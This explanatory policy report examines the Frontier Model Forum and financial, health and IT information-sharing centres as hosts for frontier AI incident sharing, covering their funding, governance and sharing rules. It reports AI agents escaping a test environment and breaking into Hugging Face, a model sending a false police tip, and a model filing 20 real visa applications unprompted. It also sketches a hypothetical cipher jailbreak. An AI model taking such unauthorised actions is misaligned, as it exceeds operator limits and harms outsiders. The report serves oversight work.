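# Member-funded industry bodies as hosts for frontier AI incident sharing

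## What an industry-hosted incident-sharing body is

An industry-hosted incident-sharing body is an organisation, run by or for the firms of one industry, that collects information about failures and attacks from those firms and shares it with others who can use it. Banking and several other industries have run such bodies since around the end of the 1990s. For the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, the nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit founded in 2023. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, fund it. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

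Such a body exists because one developer often learns of a failure that others need to know about. Its rivals may have the same flaw in their models, the failure may already have hurt an outsider who doesn't know the cause, and the public has an interest in hearing about it. The body receives the developer's report and decides how widely to share it.

The standard example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that take long series of actions with little human supervision, had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times (*Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.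 Developers apparently knew where to look because they had heard about the first incident.

Victims of an AI incident can learn about it late. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the incident, so a faster channel for notices would have saved only days. A sharing body could have helped Anthropic detect it sooner only if another firm had already described something similar and Anthropic had then looked for it.

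By September 2026, several places already had laws requiring firms to report incidents. Yet the public learned of that year's incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, as Zaheed Kara pointed out that month in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

### Incidents and near misses

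An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or breached a safety or security limit. That covers a thief who copies a model and also an agent that wanders out of its test environment by itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) casts its net about as widely: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a report from the agency, lists cyberattacks on AI systems beside harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, which is what the Trump administration calls AI.)

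A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. If an agent escapes its test environment and then does nothing, that is still an incident because the agent has breached a limit. If a monitor stops the agent while it is trying to escape, that is a near miss.

US agencies also use a narrower term, "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders. "Uninstructed" rules out actions that an attacker directed,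 so a model that obeys a malicious instruction planted in its input does not count, as the National Law Review explained in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Hoefer's example is a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, although no one had hacked it or asked it to do this.

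Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents and people can learn from them with less harm. Hoefer argued that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows a single failure. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the same case in October 2026 when he proposed an international reporting pilot. He pointed to aviation, where specialists study near misses as well as crashes, and added that near misses in AI may not trigger existing reporting requirements.

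### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one. It separates them by timing, direction, purpose and actors.

Information sharing is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, intended to help them learn before something goes wrong. Incident reporting is formal notification to an authority for oversight. It is normally one-way, triggered by a defined event, and due within a fixed period. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage while the event is still going on. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of that work, sometimes with outside lawyers, forensic consultants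 or government agencies.

A hypothetical example of information sharing starts with a jailbreak, a trick of wording that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A user of Firm A asks for nerve-agent instructions in an obscure cipher. The model complies, but a separate filter stops the answer before the user receives it, so this is a near miss. Firm A describes the trick to an industry host, which passes the description to Firms B and C, and both try the cipher on their own models that week.

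Ten days later another user combines the cipher with a second trick, and this time the filter misses the answer. This is now an incident, and Firm A responds by suspending the account, repairing the filter, preserving its logs and searching them for anyone else who did the same.

Whether Firm A must also report depends on where it operates and how bad the event was. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require large ones to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But a leaked answer that nobody is known to have acted on may not count as critical. GovAI noted that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. The event also falls outside the federal definition of a control incident, because a hostile user directed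 the model. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, whose interest extends to jailbreaks, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It had no process for this yet, and put an official in charge of designing one a few days later.

So Firms B and C may hear about the second trick only if Firm A chooses to tell them. Even a mandatory report would not necessarily reach them. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. The ten federal key practices have separate headings for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public, but none for telling rival developers. An industry host can share these lessons among developers.

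GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about who should receive reports of near misses. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to cover them. The Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit them better, since broad mandatory triggers would overwhelm authorities with weak signals and discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because firms would then have reason to share less. This argument is plausible, but it also serves the Forum's interests, since its members would be subject to the new duties and its own channel would handle the voluntary reports. The Forum's approach would let Firm A decide whether the cipher episode is worth reporting, while GovAI's would have that decided by law.

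The Frontier Model Forum stated in slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### What a host does and who can pay for it

The host first needs a secure place to receive reports and someone to read them. It then checks each report, which in the jailbreak case means finding out whether the cipher trick works, on which models, and whether another firm has already reported it. A host that skips this step forwards what the Forum's brief calls "low-value noise", reports without the context a recipient needs to act on them.

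The host then removes names and other identifying details to keep rivals from using a firm's disclosure in their sales pitches. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), describes a label for this purpose, the "Chatham House Rule" tag, which forbids recipients to disclose the source. The protection is limited among six members, though, because each recipient knows that the report came from one of five other firms, and a technical description of how the model behaved could easily narrow that down.

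The host must distribute warnings quickly as well as carefully. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Warnings circulated at a monthly meeting would be little use against these. Finally, the host asks recipients whether they had the flaw and whether they fixed it, though in a voluntary scheme they can decline to answer.

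An incident-sharing host needs money for staff, lawyers and secure systems. A member-funded host gets most of it from membership fees. Government funding makes it easier to serve firms that contribute nothing, but firms may then worry that whatever they tell the host will reach a regulator. A compulsory levy makes every firm in the industry pay, and usually requires a law. The remaining source is philanthropy. New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a university-based centre for independent evaluation of AI systems, is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. It is not a sharing host, but its funding suggests that sums of this size are available from sources other than member fees.

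### The Traffic Light Protocol and originator control

Firms share more readily when they can limit where their information goes. Security teams commonly do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that senders use to show how widely recipients may share the information. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, published the current version in August 2022. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains what each label means, including for managers of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). An ISAC is a sector body that collects threat information from its members, analyses it and sends it back to them.

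| Label | Who may see the information | What an ISAC's managers may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | Pass it to nobody |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation | Pass it to members only with the sender's permission |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Pass it to members, if the sender addressed it to the ISAC |
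| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Pass it to members within that community |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

The labels are based on originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. For example, if a member sends the ISAC a report marked AMBER+STRICT, the ISAC's managers may not show it to other members until the sender agrees. Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to obtain a written exception, make a standing agreement with the sender, or ask each time.

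The labels are not legally binding and do not override legal obligations, so Firm A could not escape a state reporting deadline by marking its account of the jailbreak RED. They also restrict sharing information more tightly than using it. CISA tells government security staff that they may use AMBER+STRICT material to protect outside organisations as long as they do not share the document with those organisations. An AI host that interpreted the rule the same way could help an outside developer test its filters against enciphered requests without handing over Firm A's report.

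### Where ISACs came from

The ISAC dates from Presidential Decision Directive 63, a US policy on protecting critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telecommunications. In a white paper on the directive dated 22 May 1998, the Clinton Administration (1998) said it would "strongly encourage" infrastructure owners to create a centre to gather, analyse and sanitise their information and share it with industry and a new warning centre at the FBI. It left the design to the private sector but suggested partly modelling the centre on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with technical expertise and no regulatory or law-enforcement mission. Officials had 180 days to identify ways the federal government could help start the centre. The passage on the ISAC does not specify who would pay the running costs after that.

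### Three tests for a member-funded host

A host with these origins can be useful to its members and still fail everyone else. Three tests help assess that risk: whether the host can include non-members, publish findings its members dislike, and act against a dominant funder, meaning a member whose withdrawal of money, data or staff would seriously weaken it.

Non-members include smaller developers, users of openly available models, independent researchers and victims such as the Philadelphia police. They know things that members don't. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads, a finding Matias and Zhang consider more concerning than the OpenAI break-in. But members pay fees partly for access to warnings. If outsiders get the same warnings for free,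 some will be free riders, who take shared information and contribute little or none, and paying members may question whether membership is worth the fee. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that a confidential report will leak.

Publication also creates a problem for the host, because the most useful reports are the riskiest for the companies that write them. A candid report says what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer observed that this could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to an engineer. The Frontier Model Forum itself expects sharing to lose its value quickly if participants fear penalties, liability or competitive disadvantage. A host that publicly embarrasses a member can therefore lose that member's next report as well as its fee. Originator control may prevent publication in the first place,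 since much of what the host would want to publish belongs to the firm it would embarrass.

Acting against a member could mean pressing it to fix a flaw, warning others about it by name, suspending it, or referring it to a regulator. Suppose six members pay equal fees and one leaves after such a dispute. The other five could perhaps make up the lost sixth of the host's budget, but they could not replace what the host would have learned about that firm's models. Managers know this in advance, so they can be reluctant to act even if no member threatens to leave. If this happens often enough, the host becomes captured, meaning that it serves the interests of the firms it depends on over its stated purpose. It then needs an external backstop, a regulator, insurer or court that can act when the host does not, because a voluntary body has little leverage over members who can leave.

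## How the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement works

The Frontier Model Forum is classed as a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such a group pays no income tax on its members' fees. Unlike a charity, it can exist to serve its member businesses and can lobby without limit. The Forum states that it does not lobby, and on its first tax return it reported spending no more than $2,000 on in-house lobbying that year.

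The Frontier Model Forum gets almost all its operating money from its members. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, an online copy of the Forum's return for July 2023 to June 2024, shows $2,000,000 in membership dues out of total revenue of $2,001,096. The Forum spent about half of this, including $402,000 on staff and $202,000 on lawyers. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for FY2024 and $3 million for FY2025. The Forum had four members for most of FY2024, until Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Both totals would therefore fit an equal fee of $500,000 per firm, though neither document states the fee. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund to which philanthropists contributed, but that money goes to grants.

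An executive director, Chris Meserole, runs the organisation under a board to which each voting member appoints one director. The annual report lists six directors, with these jobs at their firms:

| Member | Director's job |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
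| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and none has a title in security or incident response. People in these jobs are well placed to get their firms to sign an agreement, and they would also have to deal with the consequences if a disclosure went badly.

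This board has no outside members. The Frontier Model Forum promised at its launch in 2023 to establish an Advisory Board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. It apparently never did. Its later descriptions of its governance mention only the executive director and the board of member representatives, and the annual report lists no advisers.

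The Forum does not appear to have published its bylaws either. In the section of its tax form on public access to governing documents, the Forum said it had spent its first year developing them, had added information about governance to its website and planned to do more. It also reported that it had no audited accounts, no whistleblower policy and no policy on keeping or destroying documents. That is understandable, since the Forum hired its director in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, and it may have fixed all of this since. These policies matter more now that it handles confidential reports from rival firms.

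### What the agreement covers

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum shared lessons from work its members had already published. Anthropic had published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI had published reports on the threats it was seeing, and the Forum briefed researchers at the other members on the main lessons. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, describes these briefings and the year of work with members' experts and lawyers that preceded the agreement. The agreement lets the firms share unpublished material.

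The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A firm might share an attacker's identity or methods. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

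Only members take part for now, though the Forum plans a pilot with other frontier developers. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary and has published nothing that obliges a member to contribute. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" and told a congressional subcommittee that all six members were party to it. "Side agreement" suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership. If so, a firm could perhaps leave it and remain a member.

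Recipients may use what they learn only for the nine purposes that the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats in advance |
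| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Do research that promotes responsible development and supports independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
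| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

The list does not permit commercial use, but this limit would be hard to enforce. If Firm A warns that its new model has become much better at designing viruses, Firm B's researchers learn something about how fast Firm A is progressing, and they cannot forget it when they plan their next model. The list also does not permit warning Firm A's customers. The full agreement may deal with both problems, but the Forum has not published it.

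The Forum has described its legal and technical safeguards only in general terms. It says they keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. Its published descriptions do not mention the Traffic Light Protocol or any other labels. Some legal questions evidently remain unresolved. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that firms needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under existing antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when information that a firm volunteers to a government agency might become public.

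The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* allows the Forum to disclose personal data in response to valid legal process or to help prevent death or serious injury. A member therefore cannot assume that a court or agency will never see what it sent.

### From one firm's jailbreak to another firm's fix

Firm A can clearly share the nerve-agent cipher from the earlier example, because jailbreaks are the first example the Forum gives of a vulnerability. Firm A can also clearly choose not to share it. The Forum has not described who inside a firm makes that choice. Lawyers might review the report first, but that is only a guess.

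According to the privacy notice, most of what members share is technical, such as details of vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In limited circumstances, members may also share users' prompts, the model's output, online identifiers and timestamps. Firm A's report could therefore include the enciphered question, the answer and something to identify the account. Firm A might also share the classifier that caught the exchange.

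The report then goes through the Forum's private channel. The channel is known to exist, but the Forum has not explained whether its staff test a report, remove the sender's name or just pass it on. The Forum does say that the agreement brings together the teams who build technical solutions, so the report presumably reaches Firm B's safety engineers without being held up for long by its policy staff.

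Firm B may then try the cipher on its own model, add it to its tests, retrain the model and adjust its filters, since these are all permitted uses. It is an inference that Firm B would do so. The Forum reports that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", which suggests that some reports end in fixes. But it has not published a worked example or described any step at which Firm B tells Firm A whether the cipher worked.

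Firm B also has to decide how urgently to act. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in autumn 2026, describes a method for this. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily someone could use or discover the jailbreak. This could help Firm B patch dangerous jailbreaks before harmless ones. The method applies only to cyber jailbreaks, so it would not help with a jailbreak about nerve agents. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and will take public comments until 21 December 2026. Meta was the only one of the six members that did not supply a supportive quote for the release, but that is weak evidence about whether it uses the sharing channel.

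### What members have shared

The main account of the first year is the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. According to the Forum, members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". The word "repositories" suggests that members shared at least some of this material in bulk, which would help with testing a model before release but is different from an alert about an attack in progress. The term "enhanced safety protocols" is too vague to show what members shared.

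The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask, such as a request to find security holes in a piece of software. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should answer these prompts and datasets for testing whether they answer that way. Deciding how to answer them is harder for a firm to do by itself than handling a single jailbreak, because refusing every such question would make the model useless to defenders.

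The most specific report of what members share through the Forum came from outside it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three firms were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, so that they could detect Chinese competitors doing it to their models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is a common and often legitimate way to make a cheaper model. It becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale in breach of the developer's terms of service.

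Meserole argued in his testimony that this is a security problem as well as a commercial one. The copy gains the original model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and if its makers release it openly, anyone can misuse it without filters or monitoring. He also warned that foreign rivals could speed up their AI development by copying, and that state-linked attackers could use the resulting models against the United States.

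The argument is reasonable, but distillation does not fit the agreement's categories well. "Threats" covers unauthorised access to a model, while a distiller may be a paying customer who breaks the rules on using its answers. Sharing information about distillation is also legally delicate, because rival firms would be cooperating to stop other competitors. Meserole singled out distillation as a subject where guidance on antitrust and export control law would be especially valuable.

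Distillation is also an easy test of willingness to share, because each firm loses money when someone copies its model, and reporting an attempt makes the attacker look bad rather than the firm. The Bloomberg report is therefore good evidence that the channel works when members face a common outside threat, but much weaker evidence that a firm would report a failure of its own safeguards.

### What the Forum has not disclosed

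The Forum has not published the agreement's text, the number of items that members have shared, how many came from each firm, or how quickly recipients responded. The public also doesn't know whether the agreement has any consequence for a member that takes information and never contributes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers on safety, wrote in its 2025 entries on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum has since published its February 2026 update and the list of permitted uses, which answers part of the complaint but does not show how often members share information.

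The Forum argues that limiting the agreement to a small set of well-defined risks attracts the engineers who work on those risks, gives them information they can act on and keeps firms taking part. It says broader sharing would overwhelm the engineers with material that existing channels for more general AI problems can handle. Meserole made a similar case to Congress, asking for "signal rather than volume". He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own, because this would be faster than building new institutions.

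This is a good argument for limiting what firms share, and there are obvious reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but neither explains why the Forum publishes no totals. An annual count of reports, with the median time before recipients acted on them, would not reveal any jailbreak or firm's name. It would also be the simplest way for the Forum to show that its narrow scope produces the results the Forum claims.

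### Incidents caused by a member's own model

The three categories describe kinds of knowledge, and none of them is "incidents". This matters for events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the agents carried out without anyone having attacked OpenAI's model.

"Capabilities of concern" is the category that fits best, since the Forum's examples include both offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. The "threats" category does not fit because it concerns attacks on models. OpenAI could therefore have used the channel to tell other members that its agents could escape a test environment and break into another company. But it could have done so without explaining what its staff had missed, how long they took to notice or what happened to the victim, details that would help another firm check its own test environments.

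Less dramatic incidents are harder to fit into the agreement's categories. The Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications showed no ability to cause large-scale harm, so the incident would have to come under the first category, which includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". Taken literally, that phrase covers the visa case. But all the Forum's examples for this category involve someone tampering with a model or trying to get past its safeguards, so a firm that didn't want to share such an incident could argue that the agreement was never meant to cover it.

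Members are probably allowed to share most incidents of this kind but not required to share any. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the channel after the Hugging Face break-in, or whether the developers that then found their own similar incidents had heard anything through the Forum beyond OpenAI's public disclosures.

### A possible second body

Three of the Forum's founders may soon move incident reporting to another body. In late September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the firms planned to launch a new standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed further reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety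 incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has yet specified what it could do to a firm that broke its standards.

The firms modelled the plan on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI firms also wanted federal oversight at first, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. If the new authority opens as planned, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would follow its incident-reporting rules and would presumably continue to exchange jailbreaks through the Forum. It is still undecided how the two bodies would work together and whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would join the new authority.

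## How dues-funded information sharing centres work

Some ISACs have run private sharing channels for more than 20 years, and they publish much more about their rules than the Forum does. Three depend mainly on money from members: the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), Health-ISAC, and the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC). All three, like the Forum, are business leagues for tax purposes.

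### Who pays and who votes

FS-ISAC dates from 1999, the year after the Clinton directive, although its present corporation was formed in 2003. Its 2024 tax return, available online as Civic Intelligence's *Fs-Isac Inc*, reports more than 5,000 members in nine tiers based on a financial institution's size and assets, but doesn't give the dues for each tier. Total revenue was $50.9 million, or at most about $10,000 per member on average. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, which collects data from the centre's returns, lists 97.9% of that revenue as "program services", which may include conference and sponsorship income as well as dues.

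Members in the top five tiers elect FS-ISAC's 15 voting directors. Someone from a small bank can win a seat on the board, but the bank cannot vote in the election. Members cannot approve or reject the board's decisions. If FS-ISAC closes, its remaining assets go to another non-profit rather than to its members.

Health-ISAC, the health centre, launched in 2010 and publishes a full price list. It charges nine rates according to annual revenue, from $2,400 for organisations below $100 million to $95,000 for those above $100 billion, with special rates for non-profits and medical schools. Every tier gets the same benefits. The largest companies pay about 40 times as much as the smallest organisations, although their revenue is at least 1,000 times as large.

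Health-ISAC's revenue was $13.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Health Isac Inc*. Nearly all of it came from contributions, a category that appears to include the centre's dues. The filing data list 15 unpaid directors but do not show how they reach the board or how many members the centre has. If all the contributions were dues, Health-ISAC would need at least 141 members, even with every member paying the top rate. The actual number is probably much higher, because few health organisations have the revenue of more than $100 billion at which the top rate applies.

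IT-ISAC was founded in 2000, began operating in 2001 and admits only private-sector organisations. Its *Membership Agreement* offers three levels: Gold for $25,000 a year, Silver for $8,000 and Bronze for $3,000. Applicants choose their own level, subject to the board's approval, so a very large company could join for $3,000 a year.

IT-ISAC had revenue of $1.7 million in 2024, about half the Forum's, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Information Sharing Analysis Center Inc*. It reported no salaries and probably pays a contractor for its staff, since its membership agreement allows an outside company to operate the centre and several earlier filings list its executive director alongside a company name.

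Gold membership also buys influence. IT-ISAC promises in a brochure that each Gold member will get two board seats, but it doesn't promise any to Silver or Bronze members. The 2024 filing lists 24 officers and directors besides the executive director, which is consistent with about 12 Gold members. Together they would have paid $300,000, or about 18% of the centre's revenue. Most of the rest presumably came from Silver and Bronze members, who have no guaranteed say in how IT-ISAC spends it.

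IT-ISAC's website does not list a member count, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. If all its 2024 contributions were dues and 12 firms paid the Gold rate, it had between 160 and 420 members, depending on how many of the others chose Silver.

FS-ISAC also has stronger internal controls than the Forum had in its first year. Its 2024 return lists audited accounts, an audit committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a document retention policy, and anyone can ask to see its governing documents. FS-ISAC has had far longer to put these controls in place, but it shows that an industry host can have them and still keep its members' reports confidential.

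### One report's path through FS-ISAC

Suppose an employee at Bank A opens a fake invoice, which installs malicious software. The bank's security team removes the software and finds the address of the server that controlled it. That address is an indicator of compromise, a trace that other banks can search for in their own systems to check whether the same attacker has got in.

Bank A first decides whether to tell anyone, because FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, allow members at every tier to submit information but don't require it. Bank A can enter its report into SHARE, the centre's threat intelligence app, or send it to FS-ISAC's analysts or a members' email list. The report should concern something that happened to Bank A, another financial institution, a supplier, or infrastructure the sector relies on. A news story about the malware would not count as a submission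 unless Bank A could connect it to events at the bank.

FS-ISAC removes Bank A's name from the alert unless the bank explicitly agrees to appear in it. The centre still knows who sent the report, because its software validates the sender. This lets it keep out fake reports without revealing Bank A's identity to other members.

The software then extracts the server address and compares it with commercial databases and earlier reports. FS-ISAC's rules are a little unclear about when a person gets involved. They describe analysts assessing every submission, but also automatic processing for reports entered directly into SHARE and manual processing for those that arrive by other routes. These checks are good at showing whether the server is a known threat, but less useful for confirming Bank A's account of how the attacker got in. Even the basic check would be harder for an AI host, because it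 would have to try a new jailbreak on several firms' models to see which are affected.

Bank A also chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label. If it doesn't, the report defaults to AMBER. FS-ISAC lets recipients share an AMBER report outside their own organisations only with service providers that are contractually bound to keep it confidential. If Bank A chooses GREEN, recipients may also share the report with trusted government bodies and operators of other critical infrastructure. A bank that leaves FS-ISAC must still obey the AMBER and RED labels on information it received.

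Next, FS-ISAC sends the alert to groups of members, which it can define by tier, region or shared interest. Some members also take an automated feed of indicators that security software can read, so Bank B's systems could block the server before anyone there has read the alert. The feed partly addresses the worry at the NIST workshop that automated attacks may move faster than human responders, though it works best for simple facts such as a server address. In a crisis, FS-ISAC can also contact members directly using the details in their profiles.

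Other members can respond in CONNECT, FS-ISAC's secure chat, or on its regional threat calls, which take place twice a month. Bank B might recognise the server and add that the attacker also uses fake delivery notices. Regional committees of members use such information to set a threat level for the sector. But the rules do not require Bank B to report whether it found the malware or blocked the server, so Bank A may never learn whether its warning helped.

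Government agencies do not automatically see any of this. FS-ISAC has staff who liaise with CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but it gives these partners a member's report only with the submitter's explicit permission, and without the submitter's name. Bank regulators have no access to the sharing channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their agency's own systems. A court order can still force FS-ISAC or a member to disclose a report. The rules then call for advance notice, where the law allows it, so the centre and the affected members can try to limit the disclosure.

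### What staff can decide alone

The published documents divide decisions between the staff, the board and the firm that sent the report. The table's entry on FS-ISAC's power over admissions comes from an older account, LEADERS's *Protecting The Financial Services Critical Infrastructure and Beyond* (2016). The other entries come from FS-ISAC's operating rules and IT-ISAC's membership agreement. That agreement often refers only to "IT-ISAC", without separating staff from board, and the table uses "the centre" in those cases.

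| Decision | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a firm | Staff, under the operating rules | Board |
| Send a report to members | Staff, within the limits of its label | The centre, unless the sender restricts the report to trend analysis |
| Name the sender | Only with the sender's approval | Only if the sender marks the report "Attributable" |
| Give a report to government | Only with the sender's permission | The centre, if the sender left it unmarked or the law requires it |
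| Hold back a warning from some members | No general power in the rules | The centre, if it reasonably expects substantial harm |
| Change the membership contract | Board | Both sides must sign, except for changes to dues |
| Remove a member | Board, for a breach of the competition rules | The centre for a material breach, or the board if it finds the member no longer in good standing |

FS-ISAC's staff have considerable control over how quickly a report travels and which members receive it. They have very little control over whether anyone outside the membership hears about it, and they cannot reveal whose security failed, because Bank A keeps those decisions for itself. This arrangement, called originator control, is probably much of the reason a bank would report a break-in to its own systems.

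IT-ISAC's power to hold back a warning is unusual because it overrides the centre's normal duty to treat all members equally. This makes sense when a member reports an unpatched flaw in widely used software, because telling hundreds of companies at once might help an attacker find out about it. But the centre could also claim substantial harm to spare a Gold member embarrassment. Members would have trouble challenging such a decision, because the agreement frees IT-ISAC and its board from liability for how they use this power or for failing to use it.

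The two centres also handle unmarked reports differently. FS-ISAC treats them as AMBER, while IT-ISAC treats them as anonymous but non-confidential, so it could make the contents public. IT-ISAC encourages members to leave as much as possible non-confidential, which should help it warn more people. The risk of treating unmarked reports this way is that a busy engineer will forget to mark a sensitive one.

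IT-ISAC members can also mark a report for "trending and analysis only". The centre may then study the report but does not distribute the raw version to members. A similar option would suit AI developers, because a developer could tell a host that an agent had escaped its test environment without revealing to rivals how it escaped. The host could then count such escapes across the industry and warn everyone if they were becoming more common.

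The legal protection behind these promises is modest. If IT-ISAC breaches a member's confidentiality, the agreement caps damages at twice the member's annual dues, making the cap $50,000 for a Gold member and $6,000 for a Bronze one. The same cap applies if a member leaks another firm's information and ends up in a dispute with the centre. $50,000 would be trivial to a frontier developer whose unreleased model was the subject of the leak. Members who share sensitive reports under these terms must be relying mainly on the centre's reputation and on each other's good behaviour.

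Free riders face little pressure under these rules. IT-ISAC asks members to participate in good faith, but its agreement states that members are not obliged to disclose information. Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* define good standing as paying the fees, following the terms and obeying the Traffic Light Protocol. A hospital could meet all these conditions for years without submitting a report. Health-ISAC can, however, end a membership for misconduct, without a refund, and change its terms on 60 days' notice.

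### How well the centres work

Tax returns are the strongest public evidence, and they show that firms keep paying. FS-ISAC's revenue rose from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024. Health-ISAC's rose from $450,000 in 2013 to $13.7 million. IT-ISAC's revenue fell by nearly half between 2011 and 2013, to $245,000, then grew sevenfold by 2024. Members of Health-ISAC and IT-ISAC can leave at any time, though without a refund, so this growth suggests that many of them think membership is worth the price.

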